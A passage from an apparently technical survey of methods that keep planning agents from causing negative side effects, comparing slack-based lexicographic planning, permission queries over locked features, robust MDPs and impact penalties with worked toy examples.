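$\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person responds to a request for feedback of kind $f$, and $C(f)$ is the effort of responding. $V_f$ measures how far the agent's predictions differ from the person's answers after it has learned from this kind of feedback. The second term favors kinds of feedback that the agent has rarely received, where $t$ is the current round and $n_f$ is the number of times it has received kind $f$.

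Suppose a request for corrections has a 50% chance of a response, takes 5 units of effort and leaves a difference of 0.1. Its first term is then 0.5/(0.1 × 5) = 1. If a request for approval has a 90% chance of a response, takes 1 unit of effort and leaves a difference of 0.6, its first term is 0.9/(0.6 × 1) = 1.5. If the agent has used both equally often, it asks for approval.

In four simulated tasks, this method did as well as or better than the alternatives, such as always asking for the lowest-cost feedback. In a navigation task where some harm was unavoidable, it raised the average cost of the trip from 36.1 to 49.2, close to the 51.4 of an agent that knew all the penalties. The best order of different kinds of feedback varied between tasks, so a designer couldn't easily have chosen it in advance. The people were again simulated, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people answer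 immediately and accurately.

Real people often neglect something while teaching. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person neglected it. The paper's method treats features that vary a lot between demonstrations as possibly neglected. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

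In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these explanations slightly improved the learned reward (by 0.021 on a normalized scale), while demonstrations without an explanation made it slightly worse (−0.018). Much of the difference came from the learning program, which gave more weight to the feature the robot had named. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every group, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

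In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two possible movements that differ in the neglected feature, and the person picks the better one. In simulation, this approach did 13% better than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a second study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and the explanations improved the learned reward.

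All of this research assumes that the agent already has the relevant feature. Both studies by Merker, Walker and Bobu start from a list of candidate features and use a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. The first study instructs the language model to mark a feature as unnecessary if its importance is unclear. This spares people pointless questions about a fork on the table, but it's a poor default for side effects, which often involve things that seem unrelated to the task. If the language model marked the rug as unnecessary, the robot would never ask about it.

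### Teaching the agent a new feature

An agent has to notice that it lacks a feature before it can ask for one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how an agent can recognize that its representation can't express what a person is trying to teach. Contradictory answers are a useful sign. In the rug room, ten different random queries have about a 92% chance of including at least one push over the rug and one over bare floor. If the owner's answers are accurate and the harm always follows from the push, two different penalties for pushes that look the same to the agent prove that a feature is missing. The random forest averages the two penalties, which hides this evidence.

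Some methods let people teach an agent a missing feature by demonstration. In feature expansive reward learning (FERL), by Bobu and colleagues, a person guides a robot arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns the feature as a function whose value decreases along the path.

When a person corrects an agent by moving its arm, the movement can have several explanations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested a scene with a cup beside a laptop. When the person moved only the arm, none of the programs could identify the laptop as the object to avoid. The researchers therefore replayed the same arm movement while the person moved the laptop out of the way, and one of the programs then learned a penalty close to the correct one.

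They also tested a rule that the arm must avoid the laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. FERL receives no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned the same penalty for open and closed cups. The box-pushing agent without the surface type failed in the same way. Two of the new programs, which receive this information, made almost no error with the closed cup. But the researchers specified properties such as "open", "fragile" and "hot" by hand, and generated all the movements themselves. They plan to test the method with users.

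A person could use a method like this to teach a robot about the rug even if the designer had never thought of it, as long as the robot's inputs distinguish rug from bare floor. The method wouldn't help with a pump that disturbs a sleeping neighbor if none of the agent's sensors detect whether the neighbor is home.

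## Which proposals put a limit on the harm?

A robot that has learned from its owner to avoid the rug may still cross it if the detour takes longer than she allows, so she might want to know in advance how much damage it could do. Several proposals for reducing side effects offer guarantees, but these cover different quantities, and each holds only if the planner already has certain information.

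### Task first, side effects second

The 2022 method of Saisubramanian and colleagues ranks the task above the learned penalty. It uses a lexicographic MDP with slack, a type of model that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) and tested on semi-autonomous driving. The name refers to the way dictionaries sort words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match.

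If the slack is zero, the penalty only breaks ties between equally good plans. The rug room has only one fastest route, so the robot takes it no matter how large the penalty is. The pump next to the occupied house would stay loud for the same reason. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward function can express this strict ordering of objectives. A single reward function always implies some rate at which a cleaner rug makes up for extra pushes, and a strict ordering has no such rate.

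Slack turns the tie into a margin. If $V_1^*$ is the most task reward that any policy can earn from the start and $\delta$ is the slack, the planner may use any policy $\pi$ with

$$V_1^*-V_1^\pi\le\delta,$$

and it picks the one with the lowest penalty.

### The least slack that avoids all harm

An owner who guesses the slack may set it too low to help, so the 2022 paper gives a procedure for calculating it. The planner first solves the task as usual and records the value of the best policy. It then disables every action that has any chance of causing a side effect and solves the task again. The difference between the two values is the smallest slack that lets the agent finish without harm. If the second problem has no solution, the procedure returns infinity.

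In the rug room, the first solution costs 4 pushes. Disabling the pushes from the two rug squares closes the direct route, so the second solution costs 6 and the slack is 2. If each push over the rug carries a penalty of 10, the results are:

| Slack | Route | Pushes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | Direct | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | Detour | 6 | 0 |

A slack of 1 doesn't help, because the only way to use one extra push is to push against a wall. If the rug covered both rows, the planner would have no route left after disabling the harmful pushes, and the calculated slack would be infinite.

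Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the minimum slack if the harm is avoidable and the planner knows $N$, the probability of a side effect. In practice, the agent has only a prediction of $N$ learned from feedback. If the agent fails to predict that an action is harmful, the procedure leaves that action enabled and returns too small a slack.

The procedure also treats a tiny risk like a certainty. The robot beside the road can slide at either speed, so the procedure would disable both kinds of step and return infinity, even though going slowly would prevent four in five slides. The 2022 paper considers only harm that always follows from an action, so this problem doesn't arise there.

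### What happened with less slack

To test how much the exact amount of slack matters, the researchers gave their simulated box-pushers and cars between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack. The agents had already learned the penalties from 7,000 queries or 100 episodes of exploration. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the cost of the task hardly changed.

The fall is gradual here, unlike the sudden drop in the rug room, probably because a trip across a large grid can involve several separate hazards. A car with half the slack it needs can still slow down for some of the puddles.

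For problems where every route did some harm, the procedure returned no usable number. The researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task because the values calculated for problems with avoidable harm were usually within 15%. This figure depends on the layout of the test problems. In the rug room, the necessary slack is 50% of the cost of the task, so 15% would change nothing.

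Avoiding all harm may also not be worth the loss in task performance. In an example from the paper, the agent needs a slack of 50% of the task's value to avoid harm entirely, and the procedure returns that value even though a slack of 25% would leave a penalty of only 3. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest showing the user solutions for several values of slack and letting her choose.

### An allowance for every step

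The owner thinks of slack as a total for the trip, but the planner needs a rule for individual actions. The 2022 paper uses the rule of Wray and colleagues, under which an action is available for reducing side effects only if

$$\max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

where $Q_1$ is the action value for the task. Each step can then lose at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. The discounted losses add up to no more than $\delta$, so the limit on the total is safe.

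For some tasks, however, the rule is much stricter than the limit on total cost requires. With a discount factor of 0.95, the direct route in the rug room has a total cost of about 3.71 and the detour about 5.30. A slack equal to the difference, 1.59, allows a loss of only 0.08 at each step. The robot loses the whole 1.59 at the first push away from the direct route, so the rule forbids the detour. To allow that push, the owner would need a slack of about 32. Never delivering the box has a total cost of only 20, so a slack that large would guarantee nothing about the task.

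This problem does not arise with the pump. Switching from loud to quiet loses 0.01 at every step, and a total slack of 0.2 allows exactly that much. The rule therefore works better for harm that an agent can avoid by giving up a little at every step, such as noise, than for harm that it can avoid only by giving up a lot in one choice.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a similar tolerance. Its planner keeps every action that is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best for one objective, then moves on to the next objective. Because the margin applies at each step, losses over a 100-step trip could reach 100$\varepsilon$.

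### Why slack does not cap the harm

Slack limits how much task reward the agent gives up. It reduces harm only if the penalty includes that harm, and even then it does not limit how much harm the agent can cause. With a slack of 1, the robot in the rug room crosses an heirloom rug as readily as an ordinary one.

Extra slack can even lead to new harm, because the agent may cause harm it doesn't know about while using the slack to reduce the harm it does know about. If the upper row has a vase that the learned penalty doesn't cover, a robot with no slack takes the direct route and never goes near it. With a slack of 2, the robot goes around the rug and may knock the vase over.

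To limit harm, a planner has to rank avoiding it above completing the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first, but they acknowledge that this order may have to change when a side effect threatens safety. With the order reversed, the robot would go around the rug however long the detour was.

A constrained MDP is less extreme. It limits the expected harm, so the harm on a given day can exceed the limit. If the owner allows an expected harm of 10, the policy with the fewest expected pushes in the rug room is to toss a coin at the start to choose the route. This policy averages 5 pushes and a harm of 10, but on half of all days the harm is 20. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that lexicographic MDPs, unlike constrained ones, always have a fixed policy that is best from every starting state.

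### Asking before changing anything

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from the opposite assumption, that the agent may not change anything without permission. Their agent sorts the features of its state into three groups. It may change the free features, such as its own position, and must never change the locked ones. It treats the rest, whose status is unknown, as locked until a person says otherwise.

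The planner then looks for the best policy that leaves all locked and unknown features as they were. Zhang and colleagues compute it by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. The variable $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The safety constraint is

$$x(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.}$$

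In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The shortest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, with or without moving one of two boxes. The robot doesn't know whether the owner minds any of this. It also doesn't know whether the owner would mind it disturbing another box and door, but no good route does that, so asking about them would waste the owner's time.

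To find which features to ask about, the program first plans as if the owner allowed everything and notes which features the best route changes. It then locks some of those features and plans again, and repeats this until it finds no new features. In the example, this leaves four relevant features, which can be locked or free in 16 combinations. The program can skip 11 of these because an earlier plan already solves them.

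### Which question to ask

In the 2018 paper, the agent already has a safe route and may ask the owner one question about at most $k$ features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off the agent is than if it had asked the best possible question, given what the owner turns out to allow.

For example, a robot in a house might have a safe route through the garden that takes 20 steps, a route over the carpet that takes 4, and a route through a closed door that takes 6. It may ask the owner about either the carpet or the door, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the owner forbids dirtying it but would have allowed opening the door. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of 6, a regret of 14. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner forbids opening it but would have allowed dirtying the carpet,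 a regret of 20 − 4 = 16. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, which has the lower worst-case regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. Their program found the same questions as an exhaustive search and took much less time as $k$ grew. A simpler method that built the question greedily did nearly as well for small questions, and the difference was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten carpets were relevant.

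These results measure efficiency. The robot does no forbidden damage under any of the methods, because the constraint applies to its route whichever question it asks. If it asks a poor question, it stays on the garden path, which is slow but safe.

### When no safe plan is known

Sometimes every route disturbs something the agent is unsure about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the agent ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. They also require the agent to reach the goal, since otherwise standing still would count as a safe policy.

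The agent starts with an estimate of how likely the owner is to allow each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. In one of their examples, two routes both disturb one feature, say a hall carpet. One route also moves a box, and the other also opens a door. The owner has a 50% chance of allowing the dirty carpet and a 60% chance of allowing each of the other changes.

The best first question is often about something that many routes share. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Picking the most promising route and asking first for the permission most likely to be granted, the box or the door, takes 2.24.

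Working out the exact best order of questions is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues' faster methods combine two measures of progress, one toward finding a safe route and one toward ruling out every route. These methods needed nearly as few questions with far less computation, and did well in a larger room with 40 carpets.

If the agent proves that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the person. If the rug is wall-to-wall and the owner refuses to have it dirtied, the robot never moves the box. In their overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues call this a drawback when people would accept some harm to get the task done. A slack-based robot would deliver the box and dirty the rug as little as its slack allowed.

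### The limit covers only listed features

Locking features puts a limit on the harm. If the model is right, the agent makes no unauthorized change to any locked feature, whether it concerns an heirloom or a doormat, and nobody has to quantify the damage.

But the agent in these studies knows the complete MDP, and someone has given it a list of features that the owner understands. The model of the original rug room has no feature for dirt, so the agent can't lock that feature or ask the owner about it. Adding the feature isn't enough either, because the model could still wrongly predict that a push leaves the rug clean. The direct route would then satisfy the constraint in the model, and the robot would still dirty the real rug.

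A longer list protects more things but also forbids more actions and requires more questions. Zhang and colleagues keep the number of questions manageable by asking only about relevant features. They also suggest grouping features, so that one answer could cover all the boxes in a room. The 2018 paper also describes features that the agent may change if it restores them, such as a door that it opens and then closes.

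### Planning for the worst transition model

A designer who isn't sure how actions turn out can give the planner a set $\mathcal T$ of possible transition functions instead of one. A robust MDP is a model of this kind, in which the planner chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{T\in\mathcal T}\ V_T^\pi(s_0).$$

If the true transition function is in the set, the agent will earn at least this much reward on average.

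Suppose the robot beside the road has the same costs as before, but the designer knows only that the chance of a slide on a fast step is between 0 and 10%. A fast step then has an expected cost between 1 and 2.5, while a slow step still costs 2.3. The robust planner goes slowly because the worst case for a fast step, 2.5, is higher than 2.3.

Critics of worst-case planning say it can be too cautious. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) instead minimizes the largest regret, which here is the gap between a policy's result and the best possible result under the same transition function. The fast step's regret is at most 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2, while the slow step's can reach 2.3 − 1 = 1.3 if fast steps never slide. The regret planner therefore chooses the fast step, despite the risk of slides. That choice is reasonable if 15 is the right penalty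 for a slide, but limiting regret does not necessarily limit slides.

Robust planning can prevent a side effect when the designer has included its cost but is unsure whether an action causes it. Suppose a dirty rug costs 10, and the set of models includes one in which pushing dirties the rug and another in which it doesn't. The worst-case cost is then 14 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

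Without that cost, the direct route takes 4 pushes in both models and the robot crosses the rug. Like the bounds on value loss, the guarantee covers only the reward the designer wrote down.

### Penalties for changing the world

Locked features and robust planning both need someone to specify what matters. Impact penalties try to avoid this by discouraging large changes of any kind. For example, relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states unreachable.

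Suppose the rug room's state includes whether the rug is clean, any push from a rug square dirties the rug permanently, and the task does not end at the goal. The room then has 20 states, 10 with a clean rug and 10 with a dirty one, and the robot can reach all of them from the start. After it crosses the rug, it can reach only the 10 dirty ones, half as many.

If the robot receives a single penalty of $\beta$ times the lost share at the end of the trip, the total penalty is 4 + 0.5$\beta$ for the direct route and 6 for the detour. It goes around the rug for any $\beta$ above 4, even without being told that dirt is bad.

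This kind of penalty does limit the change that it measures. Let $D$ be the measured change of the policy that the planner picks, and let $L$ be the extra task cost of the best policy that causes no change. The planner would have picked that policy if the penalty $\beta D$ were greater than $L$, so

$$D\le\frac{L}{\beta}.$$

$L$ is the same kind of difference as the least slack. In the rug room it is 2, so with $\beta=5$ the measured change can be at most 0.4. Crossing the rug would cause a change of 0.5, so the limit rules it out. If every policy causes some change, $L$ is undefined and the limit does not apply.

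A limit on measured change is not a limit on harm. Breaking a vase or snapping a pencil halves the number of reachable states, because the object can no longer be intact. A penalty based on a plain count of these states would therefore be the same for both, even if breaking the vase did more harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues criticize the penalty for ignoring what people prefer, which means it can also discourage changes that people like. For example, a robot that waters a dry plant as it passes may be penalized because the plant can never return to its dry state. The overview describes an approach by Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from the state of the world when the agent starts. If a vase is standing intact in a busy hallway, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. To draw this conclusion, the agent needs to know that walking into a vase breaks it.

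The result also depends on the baseline, the state against which the agent measures change. If the baseline is the starting state, a loaf of bread that the owner eats while the robot is working counts as a change, and the robot could lower its penalty by keeping her away from it. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted from inaction, the agent has to predict that state.

Attainable utility, a related measure by Turner and colleagues, considers a set of auxiliary objectives instead of reachable states, and penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue them. If one of these objectives were to have a clean rug at the end of the day, crossing the rug would reduce the agent's ability to achieve it from 1 to 0. The overview treats attainable utility as a generalization of relative reachability, since reaching a particular state can itself be an objective.

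None of these measures needs a list of harms, but the agent computes them all from its own state description. The original rug room has ten states, one for each position of the box, and the robot can push the box back from any of them. Crossing the rug therefore leaves every state reachable, and the measured change is 0 for both routes. Attainable utility also gives 0 for both, because no objective defined on those ten positions can depend on the rug.

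In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have a person alter the agent's surroundings rather than its model, for example by laying a protective sheet over the rug.

The table compares the proposals that rely on the model, along with the 0/1 reduced model, which keeps every outcome only where the estimated risk is high.

| Proposal | What it limits | What the planner must know | What has no limit |
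|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Reward lost on the task | The task model, plus the penalty if the slack is to reduce harm | Harm missing from the penalty, and harm that costs more than the slack to avoid |
| Locked features and questions | Changes to listed features without permission, which it rules out | A complete transition model and a list of features | Changes to anything not on the list |
| Robust MDP | The worst task reward over a set of models | A set that contains the true transition function | Harm that carries no cost in the reward |
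| Impact penalty | Measured change, to at most $L/\beta$ | The transition model and a baseline | Changes the state doesn't describe, and how bad each change is |
| 0/1 reduced model | No guaranteed limit on harm, but fewer unplanned stops in tests | The full model and the features of risky states | Risks below the threshold, and harm missing from the full model |
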